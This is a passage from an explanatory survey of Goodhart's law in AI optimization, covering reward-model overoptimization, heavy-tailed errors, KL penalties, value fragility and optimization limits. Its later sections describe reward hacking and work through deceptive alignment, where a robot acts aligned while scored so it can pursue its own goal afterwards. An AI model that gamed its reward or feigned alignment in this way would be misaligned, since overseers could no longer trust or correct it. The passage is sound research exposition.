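Extreme selection then does no better than picking at random, which Kwa and Thomas call catastrophic Goodhart. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, the fourth condition requires the chance of a goal value above t to fall faster than 1/t⁴.

The proof depends on a heavy tail being nearly flat at large values. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and the probability of an error above t falls as 1/t³. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 1,000 to pass, and an option with a goal value of 2 needs one above 998. The second option is only 0.6% more likely to pass, and this advantage shrinks as the threshold rises.

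Conversely, stronger selection raises the average goal without limit if the error has a very light tail and is independent of the goal, and the goal has a finite average and no upper limit. An error X has a very light tail if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t increases, as with normal or bounded errors. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, very high scores come almost entirely from the goal, so the proxy tracks the goal very well at the scores that matter most. If both have the same heavy tail, a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error.

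These results fit the Airbnb case, where only the forecast needed correcting. Each effect measured in that case is an average over many users, and the errors in such averages usually follow a nearly normal distribution.

Independence also guarantees that the selected options are never worse on average than random ones, because whatever value the error takes, requiring a high total can only favour higher goal values. "Catastrophic" here means that the effort was wasted, not that it did harm.

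Kwa and Thomas apply the theorem to a proposal for AI safety in which AI systems write research plans and people pick the ones they rate highest. Nobody knows whether the value of such plans is heavy-tailed. They conclude that the safe course is to find a rating method with light-tailed errors.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers of language models seldom just discard outputs below a threshold. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first build a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs. They then train the language model to maximize

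average M − β × KL divergence

where M is the reward model's score. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers hope that the penalty keeps the model among outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. Their construction takes the outputs that score above some high value t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average score. It leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs alone. The divergence is roughly

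(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(M > t)]

where P(M > t) is the starting model's chance of scoring above t. For a gain of at least 10 points, this gives:

| t | Share of outputs above t after the change | Divergence if P(M > t) = 1/t³ | Divergence if P(M > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the penalty vanishes while the gain remains. With the exponential tail, the model incurs a penalty of about 10 units wherever t lies. The changed model in the bottom row behaves like the starting model 99,999 times in 100,000. If the goal is light-tailed, such rare changes can't noticeably raise its average, so the score rises sharply while the goal barely moves. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises the goal without limit when the goal and error are both light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit.

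The heavy-tail proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that under the usual penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might leave room for the goal to improve. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, a method some developers use. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model's errors, and how large those errors are. Once the average score is very high, the model loses least by giving up quality.

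Capping the score would prevent the failure but can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so capping the rewards would remove the system's incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

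Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. The best one they found was useless for the construction above, because a model that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a divergence of more than 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences and could have missed a better one. They also measured scores rather than errors, although a light-tailed score makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely.

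Later work mostly agrees with this for ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy artificially by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a small language model on these scores with a KL penalty and judged the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. The stronger model's ratings rose at first and then collapsed, while the training score generally kept climbing.

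The collapse largely disappeared when they replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs. Under the Rényi divergence of order 2, the two changes in the table with penalties of 0.15 and 0.0003 would have penalties of 11.5 and 18.4. The judge was a reward model, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated the outputs. Zhang and colleagues also observed heavier tails without the artificial transformation when they trained a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses with nonsensical text. Light tails on ordinary text therefore don't guarantee light tails after training has pushed a model towards unusual text.

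*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tails for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier measurements, because a heavy tail in this paper means that many responses score close to the maximum. That maximum is 1, so the data can't include the enormous scores that the theorem needs. The results do suggest that tails differ between prompts, so calling a whole reward model light-tailed or heavy-tailed may be too coarse.

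The tail of the scores may not be enough to decide the outcome by itself. In best-of-n selection, a system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that the result depends only on the expected quality of responses at each rank, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect. Zhang and colleagues' powers preserve the order, so the transformation that ruined training with a KL penalty would not change the result of best-of-n.

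This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the tail of an independent error, because raising M to the 8th power produces a new error that depends on both the old error and the goal. For best-of-n, comparing the scores of good and bad responses is more informative. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are correct, that a correct answer scores above s with chance 1/s⁴, and that a wrong one does so with chance 1/s³. Wrong answers then outnumber correct ones above any score threshold higher than 9, so a wrong answer becomes increasingly likely to be selected as n grows.

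### Weak, strong and benign forms of the law

The theorem describes the limit of ever stronger selection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang study what happens as selection approaches that limit. They also assume independence, and they look at the correlation between M and G among the options with the highest M. Under what they call the weak law, this correlation goes to zero and further optimization is useless. Under the strong law, it becomes negative and further optimization is harmful.

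Exponential errors produce the weak law if the goal is bounded. For example, if G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1, the average of G climbs to about 0.90 as M rises and then stays there, because any further increase in M comes from the error.

Errors that follow a power law produce the strong law. With errors of the fourth-power kind and a high threshold m, the options that pass with a goal value of g have an average proxy value of

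m + (m − g)/2

If m = 10, options with a goal value of 0 average 15 and options with a goal value of 1 average 14.5. The worse options needed larger errors to pass, and larger errors tend to overshoot by more. Raising the threshold therefore removes good options faster than bad ones. The average goal value rises, peaks and falls back to its original level. The result is worse than at the peak but, because of independence, no worse than a random choice.

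How soon this happens depends on the goal as well as the error. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule that ignores constants. Under this rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 may become counterproductive if the regulator selects more strictly than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But when they also gave the goal a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, the decline in one example began at about the top 1 in 4 million, which is far stricter than picking the best of a thousand candidates.

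Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the same words differently. They call the law benign if the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. The labels for independent errors therefore change:

| Goal and error | What happens to the goal | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
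|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, power-law error | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |

The newer definitions distinguish wasted effort from damage more clearly. They also make clear that independent noise can't produce the strong form, because a goal that never drops below its original average can't fall to its minimum.

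### When the error depends on the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that proxy errors are unlikely to behave like independent noise in the cases people worry about. She thinks a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but in a world full of lifelike dummies they would not. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

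In Garrabrant's terms, the dummies are an extremal failure and the manipulation is an adversarial one. The theorem assumes independence, so it leaves out the mechanisms behind the other variants. Kwa and Thomas accept much of this. They call independence a very strong assumption that real cases violate, and they expect complicated plans to vary more in both their effects and their ratings. Dependence could also help, since some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easier to check.

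Evidence from reward models supports the objection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality can decline as optimization continues, which could not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the best explanation is that errors and quality are dependent, perhaps because outputs with large errors also have features that people dislike. They concede that the models in that study may have had heavier tails than the models they measured.

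When the error depends on the goal, light tails offer little protection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact for goal values outside the range from −1 to 1 and has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 inside it. Among options with a proxy value above 6, those from inside the range outnumber the others by more than a million to one, because an error of that size is far more common than a goal value of 6. Kwa and colleagues say that the average goal then tends to 0. It actually climbs towards 1, but their main point holds because selection can't push the goal any higher.

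An optimized choice can even be worse than a random one. Suppose that 99% of options have goal values spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that the proxy measures them exactly. The other 1% have a goal value of −10, which the proxy overstates or understates by 100 with equal probability. The proxy is correct on average at every goal value, and it correlates positively with the goal. A random choice gives an average goal value of 0.89. A regulator who draws 500 options and keeps the one with the highest proxy score has a 92% chance of choosing one with a goal value of −10. This result doesn't depend on heavy tails, because no error exceeds 100.

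*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an unbiased proxy of this kind, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, but its tail is thicker where the goal value is worse. As selection strengthens, the average goal value falls without limit. A regulator who checked only the average and typical size of the errors would not detect the problem.

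They also simulate how such dependence might arise. A recommendation algorithm learns from what users say they want, but its earlier recommendations have shifted users' tastes more than the proxy accounts for. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy value, 61,099, had a goal value of 986, while the best version for users had a goal value of 56,539. The algorithm causes the error by changing its users, so this failure would count as the causal variant of the original four.

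Majka and El-Mhamdi replace independence with specific kinds of dependence. In their first case, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and the average goal above a high threshold m is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.80 if goal and error are independent, 0.68 if c = 0.4 and 1.33 if c = −0.4. A negative covariance helps here because the proxy understates the best options, so an option that still scores highly must be very good. The multiplier is positive whenever M and G are positively correlated, so for jointly normal variables, a proxy that starts out useful remains useful under any amount of selection.

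In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards its minimum of 0, which is the strong form. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the error's smallest value is 1, the average goal at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01 when the error's density falls as the third power, and about 0.001 when it falls as the fourth. A regulator who followed the advice to prefer light-tailed errors would do worse here. The two cases are not a general theory, but the second refutes the idea that heavier tails are always worse.

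The distribution of errors therefore decides the outcome only when the errors are independent noise, as they nearly are in an A/B test. For a reward model or a human judge, the regulator also needs to know what the outputs with the largest errors are like. *Whether or Where?* describes a way to find out for best-of-n without assuming light tails or independence. A developer scores one large pool of responses, checks their true quality, and calculates what best-of-n would achieve for every n up to the size of the pool. The calculation can show a downturn in quality within that range, but not one that begins beyond it.

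## The view that extreme, untested states become the main danger

Some researchers expect the worst failures to occur in extreme states, where nobody has tested whether the proxy still tracks the goal. In Garrabrant's terms, they expect extremal failures to dominate. The best-known evidence is a 2022 experiment with reward models, but the argument is older.

### Goodhart's Curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term Goodhart's Curse for the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high, as in Airbnb's totals.

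The curse also makes an optimizer more likely to choose options whose value it estimates imprecisely. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, five actions are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. All the estimates are right on average, but the highest estimate has about a 90% chance of belonging to an action worth −20.

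A wider search finds larger errors. The highest of the five bad estimates is too high by 116 on average, and the highest of 5,000 such estimates would be too high by about 370. The same thing happens when the optimizer doesn't list the options, because training that adjusts a model in small steps towards a higher proxy value also moves it towards places where the proxy is too high.

So far the errors are noise, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* counts the optimizer's curse as regressional. Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to mistakes in defining the goal. Suppose people try to convey their goal G to a powerful AI system, but it ends up with a proxy M that matches G in every situation they considered. In some situations they overlooked, M will be far higher than G. A weak system seldom finds these, but a stronger one considers more plans and chooses whichever has the highest M, so it can find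 smaller loopholes even if it has no goal of thwarting anyone.

Yudkowsky argues that a system that treats M as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and is careful where it is unsure, is still estimating a formal target that people had to define. Learning more brings the estimate closer to the target, but doesn't bring the target closer to G. For example, suppose the definition refers to human brains. While the system has little information about brains, a person shouting "stop" is useful evidence about the target, so the system stops. Later it examines a brain in detail and concludes that, under the definition, it should give everyone heroin. The shouting is no longer useful evidence about the target, so the system carries on.

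Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. In the normal model, for example, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. He also notices an asymmetry that may hint at the missing condition. The best state for the goal has a fairly high proxy value, but the best state for the proxy is very different from it. Making people as happy as possible would produce more smiles than usual, but making as many smiles as possible could mean tiny molecular smiley faces and no happiness.

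### When the boundary decides the result

Garrabrant gives the example of a correlated normal distribution inside a circle. Suppose, for illustration, that M and G each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only points within 5 units of the origin can exist.

| Proxy value | Average goal value | How often a random draw scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1 in 800 |
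| 4 | 2.6 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 1 in 130 million |
| 5 | 0 | Never |

Up to a proxy value of about 3, the average goal value is 0.8 times the proxy, as the correlation predicts. At a proxy value of 4.5, the correlation predicts a goal value of 3.6, but the highest value inside the circle is about 2.2. At 5, the only possible goal value is zero.

The circle removes only about 1 in 5,000 of the points that the normal distribution would otherwise produce. A regulator could study a thousand cases, estimate the correlation accurately and still not know that the boundary exists. But someone who draws at random would need well over 100 million draws before the average goal value fell to 2. An optimizer that can construct states with a high M, instead of finding them by chance, would reach the danger much sooner.

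### Goals with missing parts

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer an explanation, which doesn't involve noise, of why the edge of what is possible would be bad for the goal. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of these attributes.

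One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so the goal is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the goal rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7, and ends at 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

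Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. That isn't necessarily a disaster. In the example the minimum is zero, and the goal ends up only 1.9 below where it started. A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm:

- If the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Formally, the possible states with a goal value of at least u form a compact set, for every u.
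- At least one missing attribute can fall low enough.

A smaller example meets both conditions. Two attributes can add up to at most zero, and an attribute of size s contributes −e⁻ˢ to the goal, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. The proxy includes only the first attribute, so raising the proxy eventually forces the second attribute down. If the first attribute starts at −1 and the second at 1, the goal is −3.1. Moving the first to 0 and the second to 0 improves the goal to −2. Moving them to 1 and −1 brings the goal back to −3.1, and moving them to 5 and −5 lowers it to −148. If each attribute contributed its own size, every trade would be even and the goal would never fall. The theorem therefore depends on trade-offs that get worse as they continue.

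The result holds for any optimization method, as long as it pushes the proxy to its limit. But the model also assumes that improving any attribute uses up resources that could have improved the others. In practice, some attributes missing from the proxy may improve along with it. For example, a clearer answer may also be more honest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. The system could leave the attributes missing from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the goal. In the recommendation example, this would be safe but useless, because all the resources are already in use. It also requires protecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Or people could change the proxy as conditions change. At the start of the example, resources spent on revenue or engagement do seven times as much good as those spent on diversity or well-being, so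 the proxy works well. Once all four attributes equal 5, that advantage is gone and people need a new proxy.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in which an agent that chooses among a very large number of possible outcomes and cares only about results performs catastrophically with high probability.

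### The reward-model experiment of 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, all then at OpenAI, measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring people's actual preferences at many levels of optimization would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people.

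The researchers used the gold model to compare pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. Each smaller model was trained on 90,000 comparisons in the main runs. The gold score was the goal and the smaller model's score was the proxy, so the researchers could measure both. They then optimized a language model's responses against the proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

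For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence from the number of candidates:

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They defined d as the square root of this divergence and set the average gold score of the unoptimized model to zero. The gold score R then followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − bd)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope a − 2bd is zero at d = 2, where the gold score peaks at 1. The score returns to zero at d = a/b = 4. In terms of candidates, this gives:

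| Candidates drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. But even 60,000 candidates wouldn't bring the score in this example back to zero, so the last row is an extrapolation.

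For reinforcement learning, they fitted a different curve, R = d(a − b ln d), with its own constants. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the responses, and also more to make them worse, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same optimization pressure in the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

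They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This might surprise someone who expects more capable systems to find loopholes sooner, but both models were optimized against the same reward model, and Goodhart's Curse concerns how widely a system searches. A larger model needn't search more widely.

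### Why the downturn counts as extremal

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* divides the gap between proxy and gold scores among Garrabrant's variants. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. Suppose, to illustrate, that it equals 1.5d, while the gold score follows the curve above. The gap then has two parts:

1.5d − (d − 0.25d²) = 0.5d + 0.25d²

At d = 2, each part contributes 1 point. At d = 4, the linear part contributes 2 points and the squared part 4.

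The researchers call the linear part regressional. Independent normal noise can explain why the gold score is lower than the proxy predicted, but not why it falls. The same is very nearly true if the goal is normally distributed and the noise stays within narrow limits.

They expect the downturn to be mostly extremal, because optimization selects responses unlike those the reward model learned from. This can happen even with best-of-n, where every response comes from the unchanged language model. The best of 60,000 responses to a prompt is rare, so 90,000 training comparisons spread over many prompts will include few like it. The researchers think this resembles the theorem about missing attributes, in which a proxy also fails because it ignores something that matters.

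This division is an interpretation that the experiment didn't test. Heavy-tailed noise can also make the goal rise and then fall, and the researchers acknowledge that their noise may not meet their assumptions. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial failures. The linear part is also approximate, since a straight line didn't fit the proxy scores well. A more direct test would compare the proxy's errors on two sets of high-scoring responses, one similar to its training data and one unlike it. If the extremal explanation is right, the errors should be much larger in the second set.

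### What later work adds

The 2022 experiment used only models from the GPT-3 family, so the result needed checking on newer ones. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

The horizontal axis of the 2022 curve needs a small correction. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites research showing that the formula used for the KL divergence of best-of-n gives only an upper limit. For example, if a model can give only two answers, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

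Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the average true quality under best-of-n must rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement, so a downturn is inevitable only for some combinations of proxy and goal.

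An example shows how little it takes to produce one. Suppose true quality matches the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the worst response to just under 0.99, except that the top 1% of responses by proxy score are worthless. The average quality of the selected response is then:

n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

A random response has an average quality of 0.49. The response that scores highest on the measure averages 0.81 when picked from 10 candidates, 0.36 when picked from 100 and practically zero when picked from 1,000. Most developers would accept a measure that is right 99% of the time, and in this example it works very well for anyone who draws only 10 responses.

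True quality has at most one turning point, so a developer who has measured it on a sample of responses can search for the peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this and report that it avoids the downturn with little overhead. But if true quality rises up to n = 100, it could still peak at n = 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. The 2022 experiment had found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues found that the gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

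√(the smaller of ln N and K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it holds for both best-of-n and a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring responses.

By this formula, optimization stops helping once K exceeds about ln N. With 300,000 comparisons, ln N is 12.6. Ten times as many comparisons would raise ln N to 14.9 but increase the greatest possible gain by only 9%. Doubling that gain would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons, the fourth power of 300,000.

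The formula levels off, whereas the 2022 curve turns down. The formula comes from a model that draws the quality of each response independently from a normal distribution. In this model, comparisons show which of the tested responses are good, and an untested response is, on average, as good as a random one. The model therefore omits the extremal view's central claim, that untested responses with high scores are worse than ordinary ones. It gives an upper limit on what the data can support, and a developer who optimizes beyond that limit may still do harm.

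### Whether better proxies remove the danger

In the 2022 experiment, b fell smoothly as the reward models grew, which the researchers interpret as increasing robustness. This is the best empirical reason to doubt that extremal failures will get worse, because a modest improvement in the proxy can allow far more search before the curve peaks. The peak is at d = a/(2b), so if b falls from 0.25 to 0.125 while a stays at 1, the peak moves from d = 2 to d = 4 and its height doubles. For best-of-n, this raises the number of candidates at the peak from 147 to 24 million.

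However, the experiment may make improvement look easier than it is. The gold model was itself a GPT-3 reward model, and the researchers note that correlations between reward models could make the results misleading for real preferences. As the proxies grew to half the size of the gold model, they may have come to share its errors. If so, these errors would count as agreement in the experiment, but people would still object to the responses. The researchers also say their set-up can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want.

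Optimization will also get stronger as proxies improve. Extremal failures will fade only if the range of states where the proxy is reliable grows faster than the range the optimizer reaches. The 2022 experiment varied the proxy and the optimization separately, so it can't show which range will grow faster in practice.

### How fragile human values are

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that human value is fragile, so a powerful system with slightly wrong values would create a long-term future with almost nothing of worth. For example, a system whose model of human happiness left out only boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever.

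The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in *An even deeper atheism* and says extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for it. Two sets of values may agree within a limited range of options, but extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where they no longer agree. The option that is best by the slightly wrong values should then be about as good, by the right ones, as an option picked at random, and so worthless if a random arrangement of matter is worthless.

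Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight. It assumes that the correlation breaks down but doesn't explain when or why. The theorem about missing attributes offers one explanation, but only for attributes that the proxy leaves out entirely. Some small errors can be harmless even under unlimited optimization. In the recommendation example, suppose a proxy includes all four attributes but gives well-being only 90% of its proper weight. The best state for that proxy has a goal value of 19.98, compared with a maximum of 20.

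Carlsmith also objects that the argument may prove too much. People differ in their values too, and some endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience. If any small difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimization, each person should fear a future that anyone else optimizes. Carlsmith himself thinks many people would create far better futures than this implies. Defenders can answer that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a strong and so far undefended assumption.

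He suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining any single agent with complete control of the future and an unlimited drive to optimize it. People with different values already live together partly because none of them has such power. He doesn't think a balance of power among many AI systems would be enough, since they might all be indifferent to people.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith replies to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accepts the extremal concern that even minor flaws could matter in a system that pursues long-term results with extreme force, but argues that developers don't need to build such systems. He is most confident of this for AI systems of intermediate capability, which could help with safety research.

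### The case for a limit on optimization

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues from the extremal view that developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on how far they optimize. Its argument begins with two reasons why some gap between the developers' goal and the system's behaviour is inevitable. First, training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops before it finds the best solution. Second, the objective is only a proxy for what the developers want.

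The paper then uses work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the distribution of errors to argue that continued optimization avoids harm only if the errors have thinner tails than the goal. It considers this condition unlikely to hold, because human preferences are so complex that a proxy leaves many things unconstrained, and it treats harm as a plausible default. Nobody can calculate in advance where the harm begins, because nobody can write the goal as a formula. The paper recommends stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

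The argument is weakest where it moves from inevitable errors to probable harm. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and in one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases thinner-tailed errors made the goal's value fall faster. Tail thickness alone therefore can't show that harm is the default outcome. The smaller claim, that developers can't rule out harm, is easier to defend and may be enough to justify caution.

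Developers also need to know where to set a limit. If they don't know where the harm begins, they can't tell how large a safety margin they need, and a limit set too low gives up real benefits. In narrow tasks, they can estimate where the harm begins. The 2022 formula predicted results at 60,000 candidates from results at up to 1,000, and the method of Khalaf and colleagues finds the peak from a sample. Both require a trustworthy measure of true quality. OpenAI had no such measure of flattery when it released its GPT-4o update, and the long-term effects of a general-purpose system are even harder to measure.

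## The view that gaming of the measure becomes the main danger

Stopping training early and keeping a model near familiar states guard against an optimizer drifting into states where the proxy fails. They protect less against a system that understands how people score it. Some researchers expect this understanding to matter more as AI systems become more capable, which could make adversarial Goodhart the most dangerous variant.

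Writers use "adversarial" for three things: people outside a system gaming it, a trained system exploiting its own scorer, and a system with its own aims scoring well only until it no longer needs to. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

### Three failures called adversarial

In Nairobi, the adversaries were people outside the AI system that served as the measure, and they gamed it by sending fewer texts to look like high earners.

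Reward hacking reverses these roles. The AI system gets a high score without accomplishing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a racing game that drove in circles collecting power-ups, and a robotic claw that hovered in front of a ball so that its human judge thought it had grabbed the ball. Such systems found their tricks more or less by accident, and training reinforced the tricks because they scored well.

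The remaining failure is Garrabrant's treacherous turn. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the behaviour that leads up to it deceptive alignment. In the paper's example, a developer wants a robot to go to corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B. The robot runs five times. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, the developer corrects it, and it goes to A from then on. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there on the first run, but three times if it goes to A twice and then to B.

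If D runs follow training, waiting gives D visits to B, so waiting is the better plan whenever D is at least 2, however long training lasts. Hiding the end of training from the robot doesn't fully remove the problem. A robot that can't tell which run it is in does best by going to B at random a little more than half the time, which gives about 1.13 visits on average.

Hubinger and colleagues, like Garrabrant, classify this as adversarial Goodhart. A scorer that never made mistakes would prevent reward hacking, but it would still give this robot full marks, because the robot does go to A while the developer is scoring it.

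A system can be deceptively aligned only if its objective extends beyond the next training update, it understands that training selects it for some objective and roughly what that objective is, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such a long-term objective. They argue that deception might still be a likely outcome, because many different objectives produce good behaviour in a system that wants to avoid modification. Once a system behaves perfectly for this reason, training also puts little pressure on its objective to change. However, a system that keeps looking for a chance to defect must use computation that an honest one could use on the task.

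### A worked version of Campbell's law

A small table of projects shows how Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law works. Suppose a transport ministry funds every road project with a forecast benefit of at least 1. The goal G is the true benefit, the proxy M is the forecast, and the error X is the difference. A consultancy would profit from some of the projects (A = 1) and not from others (A = 0). There are eight possible projects:

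| Project | True benefit (G) | Error (X) | Forecast (M) | Consultancy's profit (A) | A × X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the ministry considers all eight projects, it funds projects 1 to 6. Their average forecast is 1.67 and their average benefit is 1.33, compared with an average benefit of 1 across all eight, so selecting on the forecasts helps even though they are imperfect.

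Now suppose the ministry considers only the two projects that the consultancy submits. The consultancy knows which forecasts are too high, but not which roads are worth building. It submits projects 1 and 5, which have the highest A × X, and both pass. Although nobody has altered a forecast, the average forecast rises to 2 and the average benefit falls to 1, which is also the average benefit for projects picked at random.

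If the consultancy had ignored the errors and submitted two of its four profitable projects at random, the ministry would have funded 1.5 of them on average, with an average benefit of 1.33. Knowing the errors therefore gets the consultancy an extra half a project on average and eliminates the ministry's entire gain from selecting.

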